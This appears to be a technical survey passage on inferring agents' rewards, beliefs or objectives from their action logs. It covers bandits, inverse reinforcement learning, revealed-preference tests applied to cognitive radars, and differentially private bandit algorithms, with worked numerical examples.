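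The error shrinks as T^(−(ω−1)/(2ω)), where ω is a number above 1 that describes how smoothly the options are arranged around the best one. This rate is T^(−1/4) when ω is 2, and as ω grows it approaches T^(−1/2), which Guha and colleagues prove is the best possible. At ω = 2, halving the error takes only 16 times as many rounds. With separate arms, halving the error reached after 10,000 rounds took ten quadrillion rounds. A dense set of options always includes some that are only slightly worse than the best. The learner has to keep testing these, and each one carries information about the shared weights.

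Guha and colleagues ran 100 simulated trials with 4,000 options at a time. With options on the surface of a sphere in three dimensions, the observer's estimate of the weights was off by about 1% and the learner's by 0.2%. In eight dimensions, the observer's error was 28% and the learner's was 114%. The observer may have done better there partly because it knew the best option and that option's average reward, which the learner had to discover.

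They also simulated a film recommender using MovieLens ratings. For ten randomly chosen users, the observer tried to infer each user's tastes from only the films the recommender chose. The average error was 29% when two numbers described each film and 50% when eight did. For Amazon music reviews, the corresponding errors were 13% and 40%. These estimates are rough, and the method works only for phased elimination, which is less popular in practice than other algorithms for linear bandits.

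### Two policies in a row

In a sequential problem, an agent's whole policy shifts as it learns, so it rarely drops an action at one identifiable moment. In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) imagine Bob, who speaks no Japanese, watching Alice learn a traditional Japanese board game by playing against her grandfather. They ask whether Bob can work out what counts as winning from how Alice's play changes, and then beat both Alice and her grandfather.

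Their answer depends on a model of how Alice improves, called *soft policy improvement*. She starts with a policy π₁. For each action a in each state s, she works out Q(s, a), the total discounted reward she can expect from taking that action and then following π₁. This total includes a bonus, weighted by λ, for keeping her later choices random. She then adopts a new policy π₂, which picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ).

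Bob can run this backwards. Taking logarithms gives

λ log π₂(a|s) = Q(s, a) − c(s),

where c(s) is the same for every action in a state. So the new policy shows Q up to one unknown number per state. By definition, Q is the immediate reward plus what comes later:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (average of Q(s′, a′) − λ log π₁(a′|s′)),

where s′ is the next state and π₁ chooses the next action a′. Bob replaces each Q with λ log π₂ + c and solves for r. The c terms combine into a shaping term, which doesn't affect the best policy, so he can leave them out. What remains is

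r̄(s, a) = λ log π₂(a|s) + γλ × (average of D(s′)).

D(s′) is the average of log(π₁/π₂) in the next state, s′, with actions drawn from π₁. It measures how much the policy changed in that state and is zero if it didn't change. Bob can compute the right-hand side if he knows the two policies, λ, γ and how actions lead from state to state.

Suppose the delivery robot from the previous section first chooses between the bridge and the tunnel at random, and λ is 1. The bridge is worth 9 and the tunnel 7.2, so after one improvement the robot takes the bridge with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1.8)), or about 86%. The formula then gives a reward of log 0.86 = −0.15 for moving onto the bridge, −1.95 for entering the tunnel and zero for both moves to the customer. These are the rewards of the "tunnel avoider" in the shaping table, with 0.15 subtracted from both moves out of the depot. The observer gets the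 bridge's advantage over the tunnel right, at 1.8, while the robot still takes the tunnel on about one trip in seven. But the observer can't tell whether the robot's reward depends on parcels.

Jacq and colleagues prove that shaping leaves every improvement of this kind unchanged, so observing more of them wouldn't settle the question. When the policy stops changing, D is zero and the formula reduces to λ log π, which is one of the rewards that Cao and colleagues' theorem allows for an agent that has finished learning. By watching Alice learn, Bob can get information about her reward before she is good at the game.

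Jacq and colleagues tested the formula in a small grid world where the best possible score was 5.68. The learner's two policies scored −19.7 and 0.72. An observer who knew both policies exactly inferred a reward from them, trained on it, and scored 5.68.

They then gave the observer only 1,000 sampled moves from each policy and set its λ to 0.7, while the learners that used λ had it set to 0.3. They also tried learners that improved in other ways.

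| How the learner improved | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the best policy | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer did better than the learner in three of the four cases, although only one learner fitted the model.

In four simulated robot tasks, Jacq and colleagues scaled scores so that the learner's first observed score was 0 and its last was 1. The observer scored between 1.40 and 1.54 on three of the tasks. On the fourth, which used a one-legged robot called Hopper, it scored −0.99, worse than the learner's starting point. They suspect that the robot fell over so often early in training that the observer inferred that lying on the ground was rewarding.

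### Following the gradient

Soft policy improvement assumes that each policy is better than the last, but learners often get worse for a while. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* assumes instead that the learner adjusts its policy's parameters along the *gradient*, the direction that increases its expected reward fastest. The learner can then get worse, for example by taking too long a step, without violating the assumption.

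The method also assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For each feature, the observer works out how the learner's parameters would change if that feature alone were the reward. The actual change is the weighted sum of these changes, with the same weights as in the reward.

Suppose a racing driver's policy has two parameters, cornering speed and distance from the edge of the track, and the possible features are pace and safety. A driver who cared only about pace would raise cornering speed by 2 units and leave the distance unchanged. One who cared only about safety would lower the speed by 1 and raise the distance by 1. After a practice lap, the driver has raised the speed by 1 and the distance by 3. Only safety affects the distance, so its weight is 3, and the weight on pace must then be 2, since 2 × 2 − 3 = 1. The driver therefore puts more weight on safety than on pace,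 even though the cornering speed went up.

If there are more parameters than features, or several noisy steps, the observer uses least squares to choose the weights that best fit all the moves. This fails if two features would always move the parameters in the same direction. An observer who doesn't know the learning rate can find only the ratios between the weights, because doubling the rewards and halving the learning rate produces exactly the same moves.

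Usually the observer has to estimate the learner's policy parameters by fitting a policy that predicts its actions. A learner may use each policy only briefly, which leaves little data for the fit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* gets more data by pooling several consecutive runs and fitting one policy to them all. A larger pool reduces sampling error but mixes policies that differ more, so the method works best when the learner changes slowly. The method also replaces the list of features with a neural network, so the observer doesn't have to guess in advance what the learner's reward might depend on.

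In grid-world tests, the method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* recovered the reward weights from four kinds of learner, including some that did not follow the gradient. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on the policy-gradient learner and needed more learning steps on two of the others. The first method also found a good reward for the Hopper robot, but the researchers had made that task easier by reducing the possible objectives to two features, how far the robot moved and how much effort it used.

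## What can an observer infer without knowing how the agent learns?

A rival who records a shop's prices probably doesn't know which algorithm sets them, so they can't use the estimators for successive elimination and upper confidence bounds.

A rival that doesn't know how the shop learns can make weaker assumptions. It might assume that how often the shop charges each price roughly matches the probability it gives to that price being best, or only that the shop does almost as well as it would have by always charging the best single price. Or it might ask only whether the shop's choices fit any fixed objective. As the assumptions about the agent get weaker, the observer has to accept vaguer answers or know more about the agent's surroundings.

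### Beliefs behind random choices

*Thompson sampling*, which dates from 1933, is a popular way to explore at random. For each arm, the learner keeps a bell curve that describes its belief about the arm's average reward. The centre is the learner's estimate, and the spread is its uncertainty. In each round, the learner draws one random number from each curve and plays the arm with the highest draw. It then uses the reward to update that arm's curve, which becomes narrower. The learner therefore plays each arm with a probability equal to its current belief that the arm is the best.

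These probabilities depend on both the estimates, which an outsider wants to infer, and the spreads. If rewards vary around their average by a known amount, an arm's spread depends only on how often the learner has played it, so the outsider can calculate it from the action log. For example, if the learner starts with a spread of 1 and the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the spread after n plays is 1/√(1 + n), which is 0.2 after 24 plays.

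Under Thompson sampling itself, no simple formula links the estimates to the probabilities when there are many arms. Petriconi and colleagues therefore work with a family of close relatives in which the probability of playing arm a is

qₐ = v((μₐ − κ) / σₐ).

Here μₐ is the learner's estimate for arm a, and σₐ is the spread of that estimate. The link v is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, such as the cumulative normal curve. The threshold κ is the same for every arm, and the learner sets it so that the probabilities add up to one.

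An observer can run this backwards. Let zₐ be the point at which the curve v reaches the height qₐ. Then μₐ = κ + σₐzₐ, and subtracting one arm from another removes the unknown κ:

μ₁ − μ₂ = σ₁z₁ − σ₂z₂.

Suppose a learner has two arms, both with a spread of 0.2, and plays them with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The cumulative normal curve reaches 0.7 at 0.524 and 0.3 at −0.524. The first arm is therefore better, by the learner's estimate, by 0.2 × 0.524 − 0.2 × (−0.524), or about 0.21.

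The choice of rule still matters. A learner using exact Thompson sampling with the same spreads and probabilities would estimate a gap of only 0.15, so the formula would overstate that estimate by about 40%. The formula would still identify the arm the learner prefers.

The formula also amplifies errors in the probabilities, especially when the learner is nearly certain, because such a learner behaves almost the same whether it thinks the other arm is bad or terrible. Measuring a probability of 0.705 instead of 0.7 changes the estimated gap by 0.006, but measuring 0.995 instead of 0.99 changes it by 0.10, from 0.93 to 1.03.

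### Watching in batches

The observer can measure these probabilities if the agent acts in batches. Many real systems update their beliefs only after a batch of actions, because updating after every result would take too much time or computation. All the actions in a batch then come from the same probabilities, so the observer can estimate them by counting how often the agent takes each action. With 500 actions, an estimate of a 70% probability is typically off by about two percentage points. Reducing that error to half a point takes about 8,400 actions.

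Petriconi and colleagues simulated batches of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 actions, with 100 runs of 20,000 rounds each. The learner had four arms whose rewards averaged 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, with a standard deviation of 1. The observer used only rounds in which the learner played an arm other than its eventual favourite and both arms had at least a certain minimum probability. Larger batches gave better estimates of the probabilities and generally smaller errors in the believed gaps. They also made the learner update less often, so part of the difference may come from slower learning. Raising the minimum probability made each estimate more stable but left fewer rounds to use.

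In a second experiment, the observer knew the exact probabilities but applied the formula to algorithms outside the family. With two or four arms, the errors were smaller for Thompson sampling than for the other two algorithms tested. Using the wrong S-shaped curve caused a moderate error that didn't keep growing. Misjudging the learner's initial uncertainty caused errors mostly in the early rounds, because the learner's spreads soon depended mainly on its number of plays.

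The method stops working when exploration ends. As the learner settles on one arm, the share of usable rounds falls towards zero. Petriconi and colleagues' main error measure also falls, but this can mislead because the measure averages over all rounds and counts each unusable round as an error of zero. They warn about this for the case of eight arms and a minimum probability of 40%, where hardly any rounds qualified and the small average error did not mean that the observer had done well.

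The method recovers only the learner's beliefs, but these may be more useful than the arms' true averages to a competitor who wants to predict the shop's next price. Petriconi and colleagues leave open how such inference relates to the privacy that Thompson sampling's randomness gives the people whose data it uses.

### Thirty thousand decisions, one at a time

Batches don't help if every decision is different. For instance, when a donor liver becomes available, doctors choose among the patients waiting that day, and the same choice never comes up twice. A *contextual bandit* models this kind of problem, in which the agent sees a description of each option before it chooses.

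In *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2022) asked how an observer could track the agent's beliefs from such a log without seeing rewards. They studied records of liver transplants in the United States from 1995 to 2020. They described each possible match between an organ and a patient with eight numbers, including the patient's age and several blood test results. In their model, the decision-maker scores each patient by a weighted sum of these numbers and changes the weights while learning which numbers matter.

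They offered two ways to reconstruct the weights. One assumes that the decision-maker updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. The observer repeatedly fills in rewards that the decision-maker could have seen, works out the beliefs that would have followed, and keeps the reward histories that explain the choices well. The other assumes only that the weights usually change gradually, so the observer can combine evidence from neighbouring decisions without specifying how the decision-maker learns.

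Hüyük and colleagues checked the accuracy of both using data on real organs and patients, but with choices made by simulated decision-makers whose weights were known. The table shows the average error, summed over the eight weights, for three of the seven decision-makers.

| What the observer assumes | Thompson sampling | Sudden change | Improves, then slips back |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight weights are equal | 0.395 | 0.238 | 0.238 |
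| The weights never change | 0.206 | 0.262 | 0.154 |
| Ten periods with unrelated weights | 0.407 | 0.398 | 0.388 |
| Bayes' rule | 0.140 | 0.234 | 0.147 |
| Gradual change | 0.178 | 0.150 | 0.140 |

Estimating the weights separately for ten periods of the log was less accurate than ignoring the log and assuming equal weights, because each period held too little data. Assuming that the agent followed Bayes' rule worked best for the learner that did, but hardly helped with the one that changed suddenly. Assuming gradual change worked adequately for all three, even though it treats sudden change as unlikely. But for the decision-maker that slipped back, it was barely more accurate than assuming no change.

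In the real records, two blood tests, creatinine and INR, were among the least important features in 2000 and then became much more important. In 2002, the United States introduced a score for the severity of liver disease that relies heavily on both. The tests' importance fell towards the end of the decade, as more patients got priority through exceptions to the score, and rose again after a cap on exceptions in 2015. The method used no information about these events. A third test in the score, bilirubin, did not become more important until 2008, and Hüyük and colleagues could only suggest possible reasons for the delay.

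The example also shows how easily an observer can mistake a new rule for a new belief. Doctors who followed the severity score without thinking it wise would leave the same records as doctors who had become convinced by it. Hüyük and colleagues acknowledge that the method describes how an agent is "effectively" behaving and does not identify its real intentions.

### Bidders who would not regret their bids

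An observer can also ignore how an agent learns and consider only how well it does. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) applies this idea to auctions for advertisements next to search results. Advertisers bid an amount per click, and higher bids win more prominent positions. The observer sees the bids and tries to infer what a click is worth to each advertiser.

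Nekipelov and colleagues assumed only that bidders have low regret, meaning here that no single fixed bid would have done much better over the whole period than the bids they actually made. A bidder can make many poor bids and still meet this condition. Economists had usually assumed that the bidders were in equilibrium, so that each bid was the best possible reply to all the others, which is a strong assumption for advertisers who are still learning.

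Low regret puts limits on what a click can be worth. Suppose an advertiser's bids over a week brought 100 clicks for $60. From the other bids, the observer can work out what two fixed bids would have brought instead:

| Bid | Clicks | Total payment |
|---|---|---|
| The advertiser's actual bids | 100 | $60 |
| Always $2.00 | 140 | $130 |
| Always $0.50 | 50 | $20 |

If a click is worth v dollars, the advertiser's profit was 100v − 60. Always bidding $2 would have earned 140v − 130. If the advertiser has no regret about not doing so, 100v − 60 must be at least 140v − 130, so v is at most $1.75. The same comparison with the 50-cent bid shows that v is at least $0.80. Allowing for up to $10 of regret widens the range to between $0.60 and $2.00. Comparisons with other fixed bids may narrow it.

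Sometimes every possible value implies some regret. If always bidding $2 had brought 160 clicks for $100, v would have to be both at least $0.80 and at most $0.67. The observer can then choose the value that implies the least regret, which here is about $0.73, with a regret of $3.64. That regret is more than a quarter of the profit the advertiser would have made at that value, which is a reason to doubt that it had learned to bid well.

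Nekipelov and colleagues applied their techniques to data from Microsoft's search advertising auctions. An auction platform records bids but not what a click was worth to the bidder, so researchers need an experiment to check how accurate the inferred values are.

*An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) describes a test with 120 bidders. For each bidder, the researchers considered every value from 1 to 60 and every fixed bid from 1 to 60, and chose the value that implied the least regret, whereas Nekipelov and colleagues had minimised relative regret. The test gave a single value for 119 bidders and a range of 49 to 52 for the other. A single value may not be the right one, because even random bids would usually have one value that minimised their regret.

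The weaker assumption about the agent requires more information, because the observer must know what the agent's other options would have led to. The auction platform knows this, and a bidder who can see everyone's bids may know it too. A shop's rival doesn't, because it can't tell how many customers would have bought at $4 on a day when the shop charged $6.

The observer also has to know what kind of objective the agent has. The calculation assumes that the advertiser wants profit and that every click is worth the same to it. If the advertiser had made the same bids because its manager ordered it to spend $60 a week, the calculation would still put the value of a click between $0.80 and $1.75, but the observer could not infer from that range what a click was worth to the advertiser.

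### Does any objective fit?

Economists have a test that doesn't require assumptions about how the agent learns. It comes from the theory of *revealed preference*, which Paul Samuelson began in 1938 as a way to infer what people want from what they buy. In 1967 Sydney Afriat found the exact condition under which a finite record of purchases could have come from someone maximising a fixed objective. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) presents the test as a tool for studying machines.

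In each round k, the agent faces a list of prices αₖ, which Krishnamurthy calls the *probe*, and responds with a list of quantities βₖ. It has a budget of 1. Afriat's theorem states that the responses fit some objective, or *utility function*, that increases with every quantity if and only if there are numbers φₖ and positive numbers λₖ such that

φₛ − φₖ − λₖ αₖ · (βₛ − βₖ) ≤ 0

for every pair of rounds k and s. The dot means multiplying each price by the matching quantity and adding up the results. One can read φₖ as how satisfied the agent was in round k, and λₖ as how much a little more money would have been worth to it. The agent can then have been more satisfied in round s than in round k only if its purchase in round s would have been too expensive in round k. A computer can quickly check whether suitable numbers exist.

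Suppose a shopper has a dollar to spend on apples and bread each round. In the first round, apples cost $1 a kilo and bread costs $2, and the shopper buys half a kilo of bread. In the second round, the prices are reversed, and the shopper buys half a kilo of apples. With apples listed first, the probes are the prices (1, 2) and (2, 1), and the responses are the purchases (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0).

The apples from the second round would have cost only 50 cents at the first round's prices. Afriat's inequality therefore requires φ₂ − φ₁ ≤ −0.5λ₁, which means the shopper liked the bread better. The bread would have cost 50 cents at the second round's prices, so φ₁ − φ₂ ≤ −0.5λ₂, which means the shopper liked the apples better. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −0.5(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive. No fixed objective that increases with apples and bread can explain these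 purchases.

Now suppose the shopper buys a kilo of whichever food is cheaper, which is apples in the first round and bread in the second. Neither purchase would have been affordable in the other round, so the inequalities hold when both φs are 0 and both λs are 1.

If apples cost 80 cents a kilo and bread costs $3 in a third round, the observer can expect the shopper to buy more than about 0.71 kilos of apples, without knowing why they like apples. The shopper could buy a kilo of apples again and have 20 cents left over, so they must choose something they like better than that kilo. But any way of spending the dollar that includes less than about 0.71 kilos of apples would have been affordable in the first round, when they chose the kilo of apples instead.

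### What passing and failing mean

Many objectives fit a log that passes the test, and the test can't identify the right one. It gives at most a ranking of baskets, because any objective that ranks them the same way would lead to the same purchases. Unlike the formula for believed gaps, the test can't show how much the agent prefers one option to another.

The test may also be easy to pass. If the prices never change, every sequence of purchases that uses up the budget passes. Even with the two sets of prices above, a shopper who splits the dollar at random fails only one time in nine.

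An agent that fails the test may still have an objective. The shopper who bought the more expensive item both times may like expensive things, a consistent goal that depends on prices as well as quantities. Or they may have tried the bread, disliked it and switched to apples. This second explanation is important for agents that learn, because exploring and changing one's mind can both look like inconsistency. The test assumes that the agent already knows what it likes, though it assumes nothing about how the agent learns.

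Because a single mistake can make a long log fail, economists also measure how close a log comes to passing. The Houtman–Maks index, for example, is the largest share of rounds that pass together. It is ½ for the shopper who bought the more expensive item, because either of the two rounds passes on its own.

### Interrogating a radar

*Identifying Cognitive Radars* (Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues, 2020) applies Afriat's test to an opponent's radar. A *cognitive radar* adjusts its signals and beam direction to make the best use of limited resources. An observer who can work out what such a radar is maximising can predict what it will do next, and may be able to jam or deceive it.

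In one version, the observer controls several drones, and the radar divides its time between them. The response β is the share of time each drone gets, which the drone measures with an onboard detector. A drone's price is how precisely the radar can predict its position before looking again. The observer sets the prices by manoeuvring the drones, and flying a drone erratically lowers its price. The radar's budget caps the sum of each drone's price times its share of time.

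The test depends on this description of the radar's limits. If the only limit were that the shares of time must add up to one, that limit would be the same in every round and any behaviour would pass the test.

A second version concerns how a radar adapts its signal to a single target. In simulations with 50 probes, radars that maximised three different objectives all passed the test, and a radar that responded at random failed with high probability. One of the three objectives had a shape that Afriat's reconstruction never produces, but the reconstructed objective still fitted that radar's responses. This illustrates how loosely a finite log constrains an objective's exact form.

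These simulations assumed perfect measurements. Measurement errors may make a radar that is maximising something appear to break the inequalities. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore calculate how far the inequalities must be relaxed for the log to pass. They then simulate the measurement errors many times to estimate how often errors alone could require that much relaxation. If this happens less often than a chosen rate, such as 5%, they conclude that the radar isn't maximising anything. They prove that this test wrongly rejects a true maximiser no more often than the chosen rate.

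The guarantee limits how often the test rejects a consistent agent, but not how often it accepts an inconsistent one. For the shopper who bought the more expensive item, the inequalities need to be relaxed by 0.5. If the observer's measurement of each quantity typically has an error of 0.1 kilos, errors alone would require that much relaxation about 11% of the time. A test set at 5% would therefore accept the shopper as consistent, even though nobody could behave less consistently at those prices. In simulations with three drones and 20 rounds, the test misclassified radars that responded at random as cognitive radars more often as the measurement errors grew.

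### Choosing better questions

Since the observer sets the prices, it can choose ones that make this second mistake less likely. In the shopper example, changing the prices from $1 and $2 to $1 and $1.10 means that someone who splits the dollar at random fails almost one time in four instead of one in nine. But this also reduces the most they could have saved from 50 cents to 9, and measurement errors can easily hide such a small inconsistency.

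Krishnamurthy and colleagues used a computer to search for a good compromise among the 60 prices needed for three drones and 20 rounds. At each step, the program moves all 60 prices slightly up or down at random and estimates how often the test would wrongly accept a radar without an objective. It repeats the estimate with every move reversed, then shifts the prices in the direction that gave fewer mistakes. This takes two estimates per step, instead of the 120 needed when changing one price at a time. In a 200-step simulation, the resulting prices substantially reduced these mistakes while keeping the limit on false rejections.

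To run this search, the observer needs some idea of how a radar without an objective would behave. In the simulation, such a radar's preferences changed at random between rounds. Probes that expose it may be worse at exposing a radar that follows a fixed routine. The search may also stop at a set of prices that is better than similar sets but not the best overall.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that a radar that knows it is being probed may deliberately respond badly to confuse the observer, and that their test doesn't allow for this. Krishnamurthy's later book describes how a radar could hide its objective in this way. The radar first calculates the margin by which its true objective satisfies Afriat's inequalities. It then looks for responses that make this margin small while losing as little performance as possible. An observer who considers the objectives with the widest margins is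 then less likely to pick the true one. According to Krishnamurthy, numerical examples show that small sacrifices in performance can hide the objective to a significant degree.

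## Do privacy-preserving bandits hide the objective?

A hospital tests several medicines on a series of patients, using a bandit algorithm that gives more patients whichever medicine seems to work best. Afterwards it wants to publish which medicine each patient received. *Optimal Regret of Bernoulli Bandits under Global Differential Privacy* (Azize, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain why bandit algorithms need privacy. The list contains nobody's medical results, but each choice depended on earlier results. If the hospital simply switched medicines after every failure, anyone with the list could work out who had recovered.

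Private bandit algorithms make such deductions unreliable by adding noise to the learner's averages or choices. This protects the patients but does little to hide which medicine the hospital came to prefer.

### What the guarantee says

Two data sets are *neighbours* if they differ in one person's record. A randomised algorithm M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set E of possible outputs,

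P(M(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ E).

The number ε is the *privacy budget*, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy. Suppose an observer knows every patient's result except the ninth's, and thinks that patient is equally likely to have recovered or not. After reading the published list, the observer can be at most 73% sure whether the patient recovered if ε is 1, and at most 52.5% sure if ε is 0.1. A looser version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small number δ to the right-hand side.

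Anything computed from a private output is just as private, as long as the computation doesn't use the original data again. But the protection is weaker for groups. If two data sets differ in k people's records, the factor is e^(kε) instead of e^ε.

The definition assumes a fixed data set, which a bandit algorithm doesn't have. He and Zhou (2025), in *On the Sample Complexity of Differentially Private Policy Optimization*, point out that changing one record changes the learner's later choices, and so all the data it collects afterwards. Azize and colleagues get round this by using a table, filled in before the trial, that lists how each patient would respond to each medicine. The learner sees only one entry per row, and two tables are neighbours if they differ in a single row. The definition can instead use the list of results the learner actually sees, and for ε-differential privacy the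 two versions are equivalent. In both, the output is the whole sequence of actions, so the guarantee applies directly to the action log.

He and Zhou define the protected record as one "user" who brings a starting situation to the learner. In a hospital, the user is a patient with a medical condition. In reinforcement learning for a language model, the user is a prompt, because the model produces the answers during training.

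### Central, local and joint privacy

In the hospital example, patients trust the hospital with their true results, and only the published log has to be private. Researchers call this *central* or *global* differential privacy. Under *local* differential privacy, people don't trust the learner either, so each person adds noise to their result before sharing it. With an ε of 1, for instance, a patient could report whether the medicine worked, telling the truth 73% of the time and lying otherwise. Azize and colleagues also describe an arrangement in between, in which an intermediary shuffles the noisy reports before passing them on.

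Contextual bandits, in which the learner sees a description of each person before it acts, need another form of differential privacy. Shariff and Sheffet (2018), in *Differentially Private Contextual Linear Bandits*, give the example of an online shop that suggests products based on a visitor's search terms and past purchases. Suppose half the visitors want hiking boots and half want sandals. Under standard differential privacy, the suggestion can barely depend on what the visitor searched for. With an ε of 0.5, a shop that treats both groups equally well can show the right product at most 62% of the time. This limit doesn't rise with more visitors, so the shop's regret grows in proportion to their number. Shariff and Sheffet proved that this happens to every algorithm when ε is below ln 2 (about 0.69) and δ is below 0.25.

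They therefore use *joint* differential privacy. The shop may show boots to a visitor who searched for boots, but that search and whether the visitor bought anything must have almost no effect on what the shop shows all later visitors. This holds even if the later visitors pool everything they saw.

An outsider with the complete log, however, sees the boots recommended to the visitor, so joint privacy doesn't fully protect even that visitor. *Randomized algorithms for precise measurement of differentially-private, personalized recommendations* (2023) rejects joint privacy for this reason in a setting where a platform sees every recommendation.

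### A private bandit step by step

The hospital needs to know how many patients each medicine has cured. One patient can change that count by at most one, so the hospital can make the count private by adding random noise from a *Laplace distribution*, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero. The noise has scale 1/ε and standard deviation √2/ε.

But the hospital needs to update its count repeatedly. If it computed a new noisy count after every patient, every count would include the first patient's result, so each would need much more noise.

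One solution is a tree of partial sums. For 1,024 patients, the hospital keeps a noisy count of cures for each patient, each pair, each group of four, and so on up to the whole set. To get the total for the first seven patients, it adds the counts for the first four, the next two and the seventh. Each patient's result affects 11 counts, so each count needs noise with a scale of 11/ε, but any total needs at most ten counts. With an ε of 1, the noise in the total for 1,023 patients has a standard deviation of about 49, or 4.8 percentage points in the cure rate.

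Azize and colleagues' algorithm DP-KLUCB updates its counts less often and needs less noise:

1. Give each medicine to a first batch of patients, count the cures and add Laplace noise with scale 1/ε. Divide by the number of patients to get a noisy cure rate.
2. For each medicine, work out the highest true cure rate that is still plausible.
3. Give the medicine with the highest plausible rate to a whole batch of new patients. Each medicine's batches grow by a fixed factor, such as two.
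4. Add the new cures and fresh noise to that medicine's running count, and return to step 2.

Each patient belongs to one batch, and the noise added to that batch protects them. The running counts only add up numbers that are already private. After ten batches that double in size from 1 patient to 512, a medicine has been given to 1,023 patients and its count includes ten noise terms, each one eleventh the size of those in the tree. Together, they shift the measured cure rate by only 0.4 percentage points. The drawback is that the hospital can change how it chooses medicines only at the end of a batch.

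Earlier batch algorithms discarded the results of previous batches so that they added noise to each average only once. Other researchers had conjectured that an optimal private algorithm must do this, but DP-KLUCB is a counterexample.

Step 2 is where the confidence bound gets wider. Suppose that n of the t patients so far have had a medicine, and its noisy cure rate is x. A true rate μ above x counts as plausible if d(x, μ) ≤ ln t / n, where

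d(x, μ) = the minimum, over all z between x and μ, of ε|z − x| + kl(z, μ).

The *relative entropy* kl(z, μ) = z ln(z/μ) + (1 − z) ln((1 − z)/(1 − μ)) measures how surprising it would be for a medicine with a true cure rate of μ to cure a share z of its patients. The other term measures how surprising it would be for the noise to move that share from z to x. The formula finds the least surprising combination of chance and noise that would produce x, the number the hospital has.

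Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have had a medicine and its noisy cure rate is 50%. Without privacy, the highest plausible rate is 70.5%. With an ε of 1 it is still 70.5%, because chance alone remains the easiest explanation for the gap between the two rates. With an ε of 0.25 it rises to 88%, so the hospital will keep testing the medicine longer.

### What privacy costs the learner

Azize and colleagues proved that, in the long run, any private algorithm that learns well must choose an inferior option at least about ln T / d(μₐ, μ*) times in T rounds. μₐ is that option's average reward, and μ* is the best option's. DP-KLUCB matches this minimum up to the growth factor of its batches, which the designer can set as close to one as desired.

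The table applies the formula to 10,000 patients and three medicines with cure rates of 90%, 50% and 40%, the same odds as Ruth's slot machines. The figures are approximate because the formula is exact only for very long trials.

| | No privacy | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients given the 50% medicine | 18 | 27 | 233 |
| Patients given the 40% medicine | 12 | 21 | 186 |
| Cures lost in total | 13 | 21 | 186 |

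Options that are nearly as good as the best one add almost nothing to the cost of privacy. If a rival medicine cures 89% of patients, the formula gives about 17,000 patients in all three columns, more than the trial has. Telling 89% from 90% takes so many patients that the privacy noise hardly matters. In general, privacy costs nothing extra, to a first approximation, if ε is at least

ln(μ* / μₐ) + ln((1 − μₐ) / (1 − μ*)).

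This threshold is 0.11 for the 89% medicine and 2.2 for the 50% medicine.

Azize and colleagues also ran DP-KLUCB and a closely related algorithm on simulated five-armed bandits for a million rounds. Both had lower regret than three earlier private algorithms in every test, by up to a factor of ten.

In an *adversarial bandit*, an opponent can assign any losses to the arms in each round, instead of drawing them from a fixed distribution. Regret compares the learner with the best single arm in hindsight. Asi, Raman and Talwar (2025), in *Faster Rates for Private Adversarial Bandits*, reduced the known regret bound for K arms and T rounds from about √(KT)/ε to about √(KT/ε). With four arms, 10,000 rounds and an ε of 0.01, the bound falls from 20,000 to 2,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The old bound was uninformative in this case, because a learner can't lose more than 10,000 in 10,000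 rounds.

One method turns any ordinary bandit algorithm into a private one. The learner repeats each choice for about 1/ε rounds, averages the losses, adds Laplace noise and passes the result to the ordinary algorithm. The regret bound assumes the opponent fixes all the losses in advance. Local privacy can't match this bound, because regret under local privacy grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, once ε falls below about 1/√T.

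For contextual bandits, the regret that privacy adds depends heavily on whom people trust with their data. The regret of Shariff and Sheffet's jointly private algorithm grows with √T, and the part due to privacy grows with 1/√ε. *Near-Optimal Private Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes this as the only known bound of its kind before the paper's own improvements. *Privacy Amplification via Shuffling for Linear Contextual Bandits* (2021) notes that local privacy has a much larger effect on regret. According to *Improved regret bounds in tabular RL under local differential privacy* (2026), keeping S possible contexts locally private multiplies the regret by roughly a further √S, or ten for 100 contexts, because the learner can't tell which context a noisy reward came from.

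### Thompson sampling's built-in noise

Thompson sampling makes random choices because it draws a number from each arm's bell curve. Ou, Avella Medina and Cummings (2024) proved in *Thompson Sampling Itself is Differentially Private* that this randomness provides some privacy without changing the algorithm, and therefore without adding regret.

After n plays of an arm, its curve has a spread of 1/√(n + 1). Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so changing one moves the curve's centre by at most 1/(n + 1). The shift is therefore at most 1/√(n + 1) times the spread, or 0.71 times for an arm played once.

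Ou and colleagues express the guarantee as *Gaussian differential privacy* with a parameter η. Telling two neighbouring data sets apart must be at least as hard as telling whether a single number came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on η, both with a standard deviation of 1. If η is 1, an attacker who accepts a 5% false alarm rate detects a changed reward at most 26% of the time.

η is at most 0.71 for one round and √(T/2) for T rounds. That bound is 1 after two rounds and 224 after 100,000, or 316 by the slightly looser formula the paper uses for its experiments. A guarantee that weak rules out practically nothing, though the true leak may be smaller, since the proof allows for the worst case of an arm played only once. *On The Differential Privacy of Thompson Sampling With Gaussian Prior* (Tossou and Dimitrakakis, 2018) had sketched a proof that ε grows only in proportion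 to ln²T, with a very small δ.

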